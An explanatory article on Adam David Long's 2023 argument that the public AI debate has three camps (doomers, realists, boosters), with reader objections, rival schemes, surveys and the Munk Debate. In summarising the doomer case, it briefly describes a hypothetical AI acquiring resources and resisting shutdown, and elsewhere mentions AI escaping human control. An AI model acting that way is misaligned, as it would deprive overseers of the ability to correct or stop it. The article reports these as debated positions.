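# Adam David Long's argument that the public debate about AI has three sides

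## The 2023 post and the debate it tried to explain

The three-sided framework is Adam David Long's name for his way of sorting the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). He set it out on 1 August 2023 in *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a short essay on the internet forum LessWrong. He argued that outsiders find the debate confusing because they expect two camps and there are three. In his account, doomers worry most that AI will end the world, realists or pragmatists worry most about powerful people using AI to harm others, and boosters worry most that fear and regulation will deprive us of AI's benefits. On almost every important issue, he added, two of these camps oppose the third, but which two varies by issue.

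### The debate in the summer of 2023

Long wrote his post eight months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He thought that release was largely responsible for bringing the AI debate to the public's attention. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, signed it. On 6 June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied to the general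 alarm with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he called the fear of AI a moral panic.

Politicians had also begun to act. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. *High Anx-AI-ety*, a later review of the year by the education company DeepLearning.AI, described angst that "boiled over in moves to block or limit the technology". Even recaps of the debate tended to take a side, and a supporter of the pause letter would be unlikely to choose those words.

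Many people who wanted AI regulated were impatient with talk of extinction. On Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, Mark MacCarthy dismissed AI researchers' call for attention to existential risk as a sci-fi distraction from copyright, privacy, fraud and competition, the issues he thought did need regulation. The host could not understand why people on the left refused to discuss existential threats at all, but he also disputed whether any of MacCarthy's issues required new laws specific to AI. Neither man fit easily into a debate between supporters and opponents of regulation.

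Some observers still counted two sides. *An AI Realist Manifesto*, another LessWrong post, divided the conversation into doomers and AI builders, and put Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, among the builders with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That grouping hid a large disagreement between them, since Altman signed the extinction statement and LeCun has for years dismissed fears of that kind. The manifesto also called for a "third more reasonable thing", but it meant a position for people to adopt, whereas Long described a third camp that already existed and had well-known members.

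### Existential risk, AGI and alignment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent catastrophe on a comparable scale, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A biased lending algorithm or a flood of propaganda can ruin many lives without posing an existential risk. Much of the ill feeling in the debate comes from people who think that attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), published the September after Long's post, also describes three groups in the debate. It borrows a phrase for this complaint from the technology historian David C. Brock, who calls fears of existential risk "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have" when compared with present suffering.

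Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Experts have not agreed on a test for when a system qualifies, so people who disagree about whether AGI is close may partly be disagreeing about what the term means.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It is difficult because engineers train a modern system on large amounts of data and reinforce the results they like, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A system may do well throughout training without having acquired the aim its makers intended.

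### Why LessWrong readers needed no account of the doomers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those Long calls doomers, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss clear thinking. He had already been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years, and the forum became one of the main places where people argue about alignment. Its readers include AI safety researchers, programmers and followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Their priorities show in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, which reports a members' vote on the forum's best posts from that year. The extinction statement came fifth, and "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", in which Yudkowsky complained that the pause letter asked for too little, came sixth.

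Long did not explain the doomers' reasoning because, he wrote, LessWrong's readers already knew their arguments. He named Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as examples. That was a fair judgement about the forum's readers, but it leaves everyone else without an explanation of the least familiar argument.

The argument is that several companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and nobody yet has a reliable method of giving such a system the aims its makers intend. A very capable system with some other aim would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any aim. If it were capable enough, people could not correct the mistake afterwards. Each step has critics. LeCun doubts that current systems will lead to human-level intelligence, and many of Long's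 realists think the whole argument is too speculative to guide policy while AI is already doing observable damage. But someone who accepts the steps will find it hard to treat extinction as one concern among many.

### Long and the readers he had in mind

*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* is the only post on Long's LessWrong profile. His other contributions there are replies to comments on it and two questions to other members about AI design tools. Long describes himself on the profile as the founder of LawSnap and links to its newsletter and wiki, so the forum account and the newsletter belong to the same person.

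In *All of Adam David Long's Comments + Replies*, Long told a reader who found the three clusters too neat that he thought of the scheme as a way to explain the basic situation to "smart friends and family members". For that purpose he leaned towards fewer groups, though he admitted that this always risks oversimplifying. He told another reader that he was partly motivated by watching discussions in which two people agree that AI poses real risks the public does not understand, then spend their time attacking each other over which risks those are.

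Long had no camp of his own to promote. Before publishing, he showed a draft to a friend who did not follow these issues closely, and the friend asked which box Long was in, since he had put everybody else in one. Long realised that he did not know: "it depends on which day you ask me!" His answer makes him more credible as a guide, because he had no obvious reason to make one camp look foolish. It is also a slight problem for his framework, because if he moved between the boxes from day to day, other people probably do too. Long conceded in the same reply that he needed to separate positions from the people who hold them.

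The essay's full title names policymakers and the general public, but few people in either group read LessWrong. Long had written an introduction for outsiders and published it among people who had been having the argument for more than a decade. This quickly got him expert criticism but did little to test whether a newcomer would find the scheme helpful.

Long's other public writing is mostly practical advice for lawyers. *LawSnap by Adam David Long*, a page in the newsletter directory Reletter, lists 149 issues of his newsletter as of spring 2026 and gives its stated purpose as helping emerging technology and the legal system help each other. In July 2025, Long wrote in *LawSnap* that he had spent twenty years trying to get the legal system to embrace better tools. His issues from that spring and summer cover topics such as building an automated tracker for legal news, finding lost documents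 with AI, and why a law firm should choose a strategy before a vendor. None of their titles refers to the three camps.

*Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*, from the spring of 2026, is the closest Long comes to the old subject. On 20 March, the Trump administration had called on Congress to preempt state AI laws, or override them with a single national standard. States would keep certain fields, including consumer protection, fraud and child safety. Long argued that lawyers would still have to work out where the federal rule stopped. His test case was Colorado's AI Act, which was then due to take effect on 30 June and required impact assessments from some companies using high-risk AI. He asked whether the Colorado law would disappear if Congress barred states from regulating AI development, or whether parts of it would survive as consumer protection. He also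 noted that Congress had already considered broad preemption and rejected it.

The three camps have strong and conflicting views on this kind of question, but Long did not mention them. He was writing for lawyers who advise clients, and they need to know what the law will require but not who wanted it. Still, the omission means that the case for the framework rests on one essay and about ten replies, all from the summer of 2023.

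### Votes, links and the LessWrong Review

LessWrong's members gave the post 146 points from 96 votes, and it drew 30 comments. Points differ from votes because members can also vote posts down, and because votes count for more when they come from members with a long record of well-received contributions. This was a very good result for a first post by an unknown author. Only two posts from the same day scored higher. Yudkowsky's questions about LK-99, a material that some physicists briefly hoped was a room-temperature superconductor, got 206 points, and a report on testing AI agents by the evaluation group ARC Evals got 153. Most of that day's posts finished below 50.

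An archived copy of the essay lists only three later pages that link to it. The first is a comment from 6 August 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong's sister site, under a post whose author asked smarter people for help thinking clearly about AI. Long had a similar reader in mind. The other two are LessWrong posts, "A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk" from 25 August and "Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation" from 12 November.

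A harder test came at the end of 2024 with the forum's annual LessWrong Review, in which members look back at posts at least a year old and decide which have lasted. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* sets out the procedure. Members cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and posts with two positive votes go on to four weeks of discussion. A post then needs at least one written review to reach the final vote, which lasts another two weeks. A vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a 1 ("it was good") uses one point and a 9 ("a crucial piece of intellectual progress") uses 45. Each member has 500 points, enough for eleven nines with five points left over.

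LessWrong members wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and later nominated 662 of them, about one in ten. Of those, 209 received at least one review and a positive vote total. The top fifty went into the forum's "Best of LessWrong" collection.

Long's post does not appear in the final ranking. An archive listing that marks reviews shows none for it, so it almost certainly never reached the ballot. Its absence from the ranking would not be enough to show that nobody reviewed it, because reviewed posts are also left out if they fail to win a positive vote total. "Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue", published the day before Long's post, received two reviews and is also missing. It is uncertain whether Long's post got through the nomination stage, since the organisers published the number of nominees but not their names.

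This has limited significance. One review would have met the requirement, anyone could write one, and the site invited authors to review their own work. An exercise in solving physics puzzles, posted 36 minutes after Long's essay and with 44 fewer points, received one review and ranked 118th. Long had published only one post and had no circle of regular readers on the forum who might have reviewed it. The organisers also wanted the year's most important and timeless posts, and a guide for outsiders to a current controversy fits that description poorly.

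Still, members did not object to classification as such. "Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty" and "Five Worlds of AI" both sort possibilities into numbered types, and both made the ranking. One question the organisers suggested to reviewers was whether a post's claims "carve reality at the joints", which is the right question for any scheme that divides people into camps. No one asked it about Long's post in the Review, though several commenters had asked him much the same question in August 2023.

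## How the framework sorts people into three camps

Long sorts people by what they worry about most. Someone who most fears that AI will end the world is a doomer, even if they also distrust large technology companies. A critic of those companies is a realist, even if they think there is some small chance of extinction. Long doesn't sort people by what they want governments to do or how soon they expect AGI, although he goes on to attribute views on both to each camp.

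In *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, Long counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell as doomers, along with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. His boosters are Andreessen, LeCun, Reid Hoffman (co-founder of LinkedIn), Palmer Luckey (founder of the weapons company Anduril) and Emad Mostaque (then head of the image-generation company Stability AI).

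### Critics of Silicon Valley and hawks on China

The realists are a more surprising group. Long names the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford, and two writers on American policy, Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind. Gebru and Crawford fear the powerful people who run large technology companies, while Kitchen and Lind fear foreign enemies of the United States, above all China.

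The realist camp is much broader than "AI ethics", the name many people would give it. It includes both people who want to restrain American technology companies and China hawks, who may need those companies to win. A large public subsidy for American AI laboratories would probably please the hawks and appal Crawford, a disagreement that Long's rule does not predict. The hawks also have a good deal in common with Luckey, a booster whose company sells weapons to the American military.

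One reader thought this grouping "catastrophic", for a different reason. Rivalry between the United States and China affects how fast companies and governments build AI and how many precautions they skip, so anyone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has to understand it. The reader argued that assigning the subject to the realists makes it look like a concern of people opposed to AI safety. The reader was rude about Gebru and Mitchell, and Long does not seem to have replied, but the point is good. The framework accounts for people whose greatest worry is a race with China, but not for those who cite the race as one step in an argument about extinction.

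Another reader objected to the word "realist" because it suggests that everyone else is unrealistic. The reader proposed "mundane-ist" for people who think AI's dangers resemble those of any other new technology. Long said he was still looking for a short label, ideally a single word, that would describe people who prioritize current or near-term harms and be unlikely to offend them. He had also tried the acronym SAFEr, for "Skeptical, Accountable, Fair, Ethical", but could not make it work.

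Long's second requirement for the label "realist" is that it express a concern with the near term, but his essay defines realists by their fear of power. The two often go together, as they do for Gebru, but a person could easily fear that AI will entrench a dictatorship in thirty years' time. The word also already had another use. *An AI Realist Manifesto* applies it to someone who expects AI to be dangerous but thinks smaller failures will give warning before any disaster, and who would rather laboratories slowed down voluntarily than have the government involved. Few of Long's realists would share that preference.

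### Company leaders who fear what they are building

The most damaging objection came from a commenter, Lewis Smith, who pointed out that the framework has no place for Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. All three say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, yet they are building it as fast as almost anyone. In Smith's summary, they think AI is dangerous but will "save us all" if its makers handle it properly. On this reading, Altman and Yudkowsky roughly agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about how hard it will be to make safe.

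Long conceded that this view differs from those of both the doomers and the boosters, and that he needed to think about it more. He suggested there might be two kinds of booster. Andreessen and LeCun think a catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about, while Altman thinks it is a real problem but one we will solve, so nobody needs to shut down AI development. Long guessed that Altman would join Yudkowsky in wanting far more money for alignment research, and that Andreessen and LeCun would not. Smith was doubtful about Altman, who as head of OpenAI could already assign more to alignment if he wanted to, and who seemed content with a fifth of the company's resources or less.

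Long's fix implicitly sorts people by what they want done about AI rather than by what worries them. Altman signed the extinction statement, so judged by his stated worries, he could fairly be called a doomer. He is a booster only if we sort by the policies he wants. But sorting by policy means the doomers have to be sorted again too, because, as Smith also noted, they want anything from more research to a complete shutdown.

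Amodei's position has since become harder to place. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned of serious risks but told readers to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about those risks in a quasi-religious way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but also called for slower progress in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. It argues that the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so how to build it matters as well as whether to build it. Amodei also proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He is hard to place because Long's solvable-problem booster would not call for slower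 progress, while his doomer would be unlikely to predict cures for most major diseases within ten years.

Critics on both sides found Amodei's position unsatisfactory. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Dave Karpf (2026), a long-standing critic of technology executives, would fit comfortably among Long's realists. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but did not see why the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning.

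Anthropic grew out of the AI safety movement but had fallen out with much of it by November, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the center's extinction statement three years earlier. The new statement's signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". That warning combines the realists' main fear with the doomers'.

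The signatories came from all three of Long's camps. They included Tegmark and Soares; Marcus, one of Long's realists; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos and wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything", as quoted by Ana Maria Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

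A position that doomers, realists and accelerationists all reject is hard to classify as a version of any of theirs. This supports Smith more than it supports Long's two kinds of booster. But the evidence has limits. People can sign the same text for opposite reasons, and Soares probably cared more about the charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, while Verdon cared more about the charge that it lobbied for self-serving regulation. Some signatories also have their own AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. None of the five boosters Long named is listed as a signatory on the statement's website.

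### People with more than one fear

Smith also raised the case of Bengio, whom Long's framework puts in the same camp as Yudkowsky. Bengio worries a good deal about both extinction and AI concentrating power, while Yudkowsky seemed to Smith extremely worried about extinction and fairly relaxed about that concentration of power.

Another reader defended Yudkowsky. This reader thought he would worry much more about who controlled AI if safe AI were easy to build, but that for now a larger fear outweighs that one. Smith partly withdrew the example. But the exchange showed a weakness in sorting people by their greatest worry, because this records the order of their fears but not their size. Suppose two people both rate their fear of extinction at nine out of ten, but one rates their fear of concentrated power at eight and the other at one. Both are doomers, though the first would have much more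 to discuss with Gebru.

The rule works better for Mitchell. After writing the essay, Long heard an interview in which she accepted that existential risk was possible and said only that other issues came first. His rule still classifies her as a realist, but a reader who treated the camps as sets of fixed beliefs would misplace her. A commenter who works on climate change is harder to classify. This person thought AI might end the world, but also put the chance that climate change would end civilisation at around 20 per cent and feared that humans might not solve it without help. The commenter shared the doomers' worry about building AI and the boosters' worry about going without it, and did not know how to balance them.

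Long responded to cases like Bengio's by distinguishing positions from people. The essay is unclear about which of these it sorts, because it describes clusters of positions but illustrates each cluster with a list of names. If it sorts positions, Bengio is not a counterexample, because he simply holds two of them. But three common arguments do not make three sides if a large share of the participants believe more than one of them.

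### Schubert's two-by-two table

Stefan Schubert, another commenter, suggested arranging the camps differently, in a table based on whether progress towards AGI is fast or slow and whether the risk is high or low.

| | Slow progress towards AGI | Fast progress towards AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Sceptics | Boosters |
| **High risk** | Realists | Doomers |

Long's camps fill three of the cells. Long asked who belonged in the fourth, and guessed that it would be people who think AI is not that big a deal. Schubert agreed, and suggested calling them sceptics. He said they are hard to notice because people who see little to hope for or fear from AI have little reason to join a debate about it. He gave the economist Robin Hanson as an example of a sceptic who does take part. Hanson thinks AI will matter enormously in the end, but expects smaller near-term effects than boosters and doomers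 do.

This useful addition suggests why an observer might count three camps when there are four combinations of belief. The public debate is a biased sample of opinion. The table also shows that the camps are based on predictions as well as worries, and predictions can be wrong. A realist who came to believe AGI was close would have to move to another cell or explain why not.

The table uses "high risk" inconsistently. It means extinction in the doomers' cell and something less in the realists' cell, as Schubert recognised when he suggested naming the realists' cell after "non-existential risks". The table also puts some of Long's examples in odd places. One reader pointed out that LeCun, a leading booster, thought AGI was still a long way off and that no AI was yet as smart as a cat, which would put him next to Hanson among the sceptics. Hawks on China presumably think AI is advancing quickly,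 because otherwise they would have less to fear from a Chinese lead, so they would move from the realists' cell to the doomers'.

### Other ways of dividing the debate into three

Long was keen to find other three-part schemes that matched his. In a September 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers, who include the pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are close to Long's doomers. The reformers correspond to Long's ethics critics but don't include the hawks. One reformer, Rumman Chowdhury, later signed the 2026 statement about Anthropic alongside several doomsayers.

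The warriors speak the language of competition and national security. Schneier and Sanders think some of them genuinely fear China or terrorism and others mainly want to make money. They put Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in this camp, along with Hoffman, one of Long's boosters. This scheme no longer groups the hawks with Gebru, but it leaves no place for someone who sincerely believes that AI will save the world and has no stake in the profits. Schneier and Sanders say openly that they agree with the reformers, and they attribute enthusiasm for AI largely to people's interests. Long, who didn't side with any camp, was fairer to the boosters.

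A reader told Long about the Collective Intelligence Project's "Transformative Technology Trilemma", which is between participation, safety and progress. These goals seem to correspond closely to Long's camps, with doomers favoring safety, boosters progress and realists participation. However, a trilemma concerns goals that are hard to achieve together. Most people want all three and differ over which they would give up first, so the trilemma gives no reason to expect three separate groups. It also fits the hawks poorly, since they are not asking for wider participation.

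People who work on AI risk sometimes use a third scheme, which divides experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers are almost certain of catastrophe, often putting its probability above 95 per cent. Worriers find it plausible, with estimates from below 0.1 per cent to above 90 per cent. Some of them favour pressing on with AGI research, while others think that reckless. Dismissers think existential risk should not affect policy at all. Altman and Amodei clearly fit among the worriers. But the dismissers include both LeCun and people who say talk of extinction distracts from present harms, so the scheme merges the two camps that Long most wanted outsiders to tell apart.

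All these schemes include a camp of people who fear extinction. Some sort everyone else mainly by motives, others by goals or probabilities, so the number three is probably just a convenience.

### Do measured opinions form three clusters?

Surveys can test this better than essays can. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. Experts who said that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to say that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who believed that advanced systems will develop drives such as self-preservation tended to be concerned about catastrophe.

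Field's questions could hardly have revealed a realist camp, so this result is weak evidence against Long. He asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements on subjects such as the distance to AGI, the off switch and the moral status of AIs. None mentioned companies, governments, bias or the concentration of power. Realist views still appeared in the free-text answers. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another was more concerned about slow harms such as fake news and rising inequality.

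Even the two clusters overlap, because Field grouped correlated answers, not people, and many experts gave answers from both. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The survey also shows some sign of Schubert's missing sceptics, since 42 per cent thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. The sample is small, though. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and just 9 per cent of respondents, around ten people, were safety researchers.

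Field suspects that many sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to supervising systems more capable than ourselves, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. When Field gave some respondents a short argument about AI risk and others a short, ordinary news article, their opinions barely changed.

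In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied arguments rather than questionnaires. They start with three groups much like Long's: techno-optimists, doomers, and advocates of "responsible development" who consider extinction a distraction. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, then labelled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. The 98 conclusions on human relationships were split more evenly, with between 29 and 36 under each label.

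A single question such as extinction therefore tends to produce two sides. Researchers can find Long's third camp only by following the same people across several questions and identifying some who are calm about extinction but alarmed about jobs or propaganda. Koçak and colleagues compared conclusions one topic at a time, so their counts cannot confirm or refute his argument. The counts do support his remark about positions and people, since in 40 of the 9,222 possible pairings of an optimistic with a pessimistic conclusion on existential risk, the same guest supplied both.

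Their results also suggest that people's greatest worry is a rather shallow basis for sorting them. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Their worries follow from those forecasts, so knowing only which camp each man belongs to would not show what they disagree about.

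*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found four classes among the general public, using 2024 data from a large national sample of American adults. It classed 42.8 per cent as Concerned Pragmatists, 29.1 per cent as Extreme Alarm, 17.5 per cent as Moderate Skeptics and 10.6 per cent as AI Ambivalent. These classes differ mainly in how worried and distrustful people are, whereas Long's camps differ in what people are worried about. Even the least worried class is ambivalent rather than enthusiastic. Nobody seems yet to have run the survey that would settle whether experts divide into Long's three camps. It would ask the same experts how much they fear extinction, the abuse of power and the loss of AI's benefits, and then check whether their answers fall into three groups.

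## Two camps against one: how each side sees the others

Long thought that each pair of camps shares a belief and a complaint about the third. Doomers and realists both believe that AI poses serious risks, and they accuse boosters of harming society by downplaying them. Realists and boosters both believe that extinction should not be a big worry right now, and they accuse doomers of harming society by dwelling on it. Boosters and doomers both believe that AI is progressing extremely quickly and that something like AGI could arrive within a few years, and they accuse realists of harming society by refusing to admit this. In *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, Long wrote that these pairings rest on "principles and deeply held beliefs", though they look like temporary alliances, and that which two camps agree depends on how the question is framed.

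### What the camps say about each other

Yudkowsky and Soares made the doomers' case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, Soares answers people who think the two men should campaign about job losses, AI-assisted terrorism or the water that data centres use. He and Yudkowsky accept that problems like job loss and bioterrorism are real. But they argue that a remedy for deepfakes would do very little to stop anyone building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and that audiences can tell when speakers push a cause they privately think secondary. Soares recalls dinners where guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was much more afraid of self-improving AI wiping everyone out. The politician is unnamed, but the anecdote shows why some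 doomers don't want to join the realists' campaigns. Long illustrated their attitude with a ship heading for an iceberg while people on board argue about how the crew treats third-class passengers.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the realists' case in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy. They would rather senators thought about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a theft. They argue that talk of doom distracts people from such harms and flatters AI companies by making their products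 seem almost godlike.

Boosters reach the same verdict on doomers for different reasons. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen wrote that it is "a form of murder" if slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the automation company Mechanize, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer, and chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress" in its subheading. Boosters think doomers could deprive the public of a cure for cancer, while Bender and Hanna, who probably would not regret losing that progress, object that doomers waste the public's attention.

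### Are doomers and boosters one side?

Many realists would not accept that there are three sides. Doomers say AI is imminent, inevitable and going to kill us, and boosters say it is imminent, inevitable and going to solve our problems. Bender said in KQED's 2025 podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that these are "the same position with just a different twist at the end". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a milder objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that utopians and dystopians both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic new policies.

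Hanna added that doomers and boosters are often the same people or move in the same circles. Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which everyone dies. She said its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. Hanna is right that the two groups overlap socially, but this example suggests that people from the same company can have very different views about what it should do.

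If Bender is right, Long's three sides reduce to two: people who expect very powerful AI soon and people who don't. The newsletter Understanding AI described the debate in roughly this way after a conference in Berkeley, with "AGI-pilled" guests such as Soares at one end and people who think AI is practically useless at the other. But people who share a forecast can still want opposite policies. Yudkowsky wants to shut down the research that Mechanize's founders want to speed up, and a politician who treated them as allies would quickly run into trouble. Long claimed only that doomers and boosters share a forecast, and Bender's argument is good evidence that they do.

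Doomers do make the complaint about realists that Long predicted. *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people want it to be true, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), whose author admits to wanting the same. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. It summarizes one of them as the idea that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Boosters may have less reason to argue with realists, since people who think AI is overhyped seldom demand that governments stop it altogether.

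### The Munk Debate of June 2023

Long's main example was a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, six weeks before his essay. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against. Long thought LeCun and Mitchell both made strong arguments but found those arguments hard to reconcile. He later decided that two doomers had faced a team of one booster and one realist.

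The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and the interviews show what he meant. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem", like making jet engines reliable. He expected engineers eventually to build machines more intelligent than people, and to design them to be subservient. If that proved impossible, he thought people would not build them. Mitchell said that current systems are tools with no desires of their own, which implies that there is nothing yet to make subservient. She did not expect them to replace people in every part of life in the near future.

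LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed about terrorists and other malicious users. LeCun accepted that these people could do harm with AI but thought that good people, being more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI. Mitchell doubted that AI would give anyone a new way to destroy humanity, and relied on the resilience of institutions rather than better AI.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction has several steps, and opponents of the motion need to refute only one, so their own arguments don't have to fit together. Mitchell denied that AI was close to having the necessary abilities, while LeCun denied that such abilities would make it dangerous. Realists and boosters often take the same side on extinction, probably because they can do so while rejecting different steps.

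LeCun's confidence depended on a forecast. He called the language models of the time "intrinsically unsafe" and said that if enlarging them could produce human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He was not worried, because he thought they lacked essential components and he had a safer design in mind, though nobody had built it. He bet that models of this kind would disappear within five years. With a year and a half left, the leading chatbots still use them. The industry has kept building the kind of system he thought unsafe, though this does not prove him wrong about the missing components.

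The speakers fit their camps less neatly than Long's summary suggests. Bengio's main message was that people with bad intentions, or a poor understanding of AI, would almost certainly misuse very capable systems. Mitchell thought misuse was the only plausible scenario the other side raised. She also shared the boosters' worry that talk of extinction could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits, but she was optimistic about governments regulating AI, which few boosters would be.

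Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reported that the voting system then broke down, so the organisers had to ask for second votes by email. The final count was 64 per cent in favour and 36 per cent against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains support wins even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

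A shift of three points is a weak result, especially as nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied to the email. Munk Debates (2023) reported in a notice that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the figures don't show how many people did. If 20 per cent had moved against the motion and 17 per cent towards it, the totals would have been the same.

Karl von Wendt, who called himself heavily biased in favour of Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that their opponents, Mitchell and LeCun, had benefited from being a mixed team. Mitchell dismissed the risk so firmly that LeCun, who admitted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, seemed reasonable and moderate. Von Wendt suggested that Bengio might do better alongside Yudkowsky. This is speculation, but it suggests that a camp can gain from an ally it disagrees with, which Long did not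 discuss.

### Long's other test questions

Long proposed two more motions in his essay, one on regulation and one on how soon AGI will arrive. In a reply to a reader, he added a question about whether the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, was a good start or a dangerous waste of time. He predicted these answers:

| Question | Doomers | Realists | Boosters | Camp on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
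| Does AI research pose an existential threat? | Yes | No | No | Doomers |
| Is over-regulation a bigger threat than under-regulation? | No | No | Yes | Boosters |
| Is something like AGI likely in the next five years? | Yes | No | Yes | Realists |
| Is the draft AI Act a good start? | No | Yes | No | Realists |

The last row is the least convincing. Long expected boosters to reject the act because it would stifle innovation, and doomers to reject it because it ignored the main risk. Boosters wanted a weaker law and doomers a stronger one, so calling them a coalition is a stretch. In practice, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, lobbied for the act to cover general-purpose models, and the version that became law in 2024 puts extra duties on the most capable of them. Doomers who wanted to improve the act ended up closer to the realists than to the boosters.

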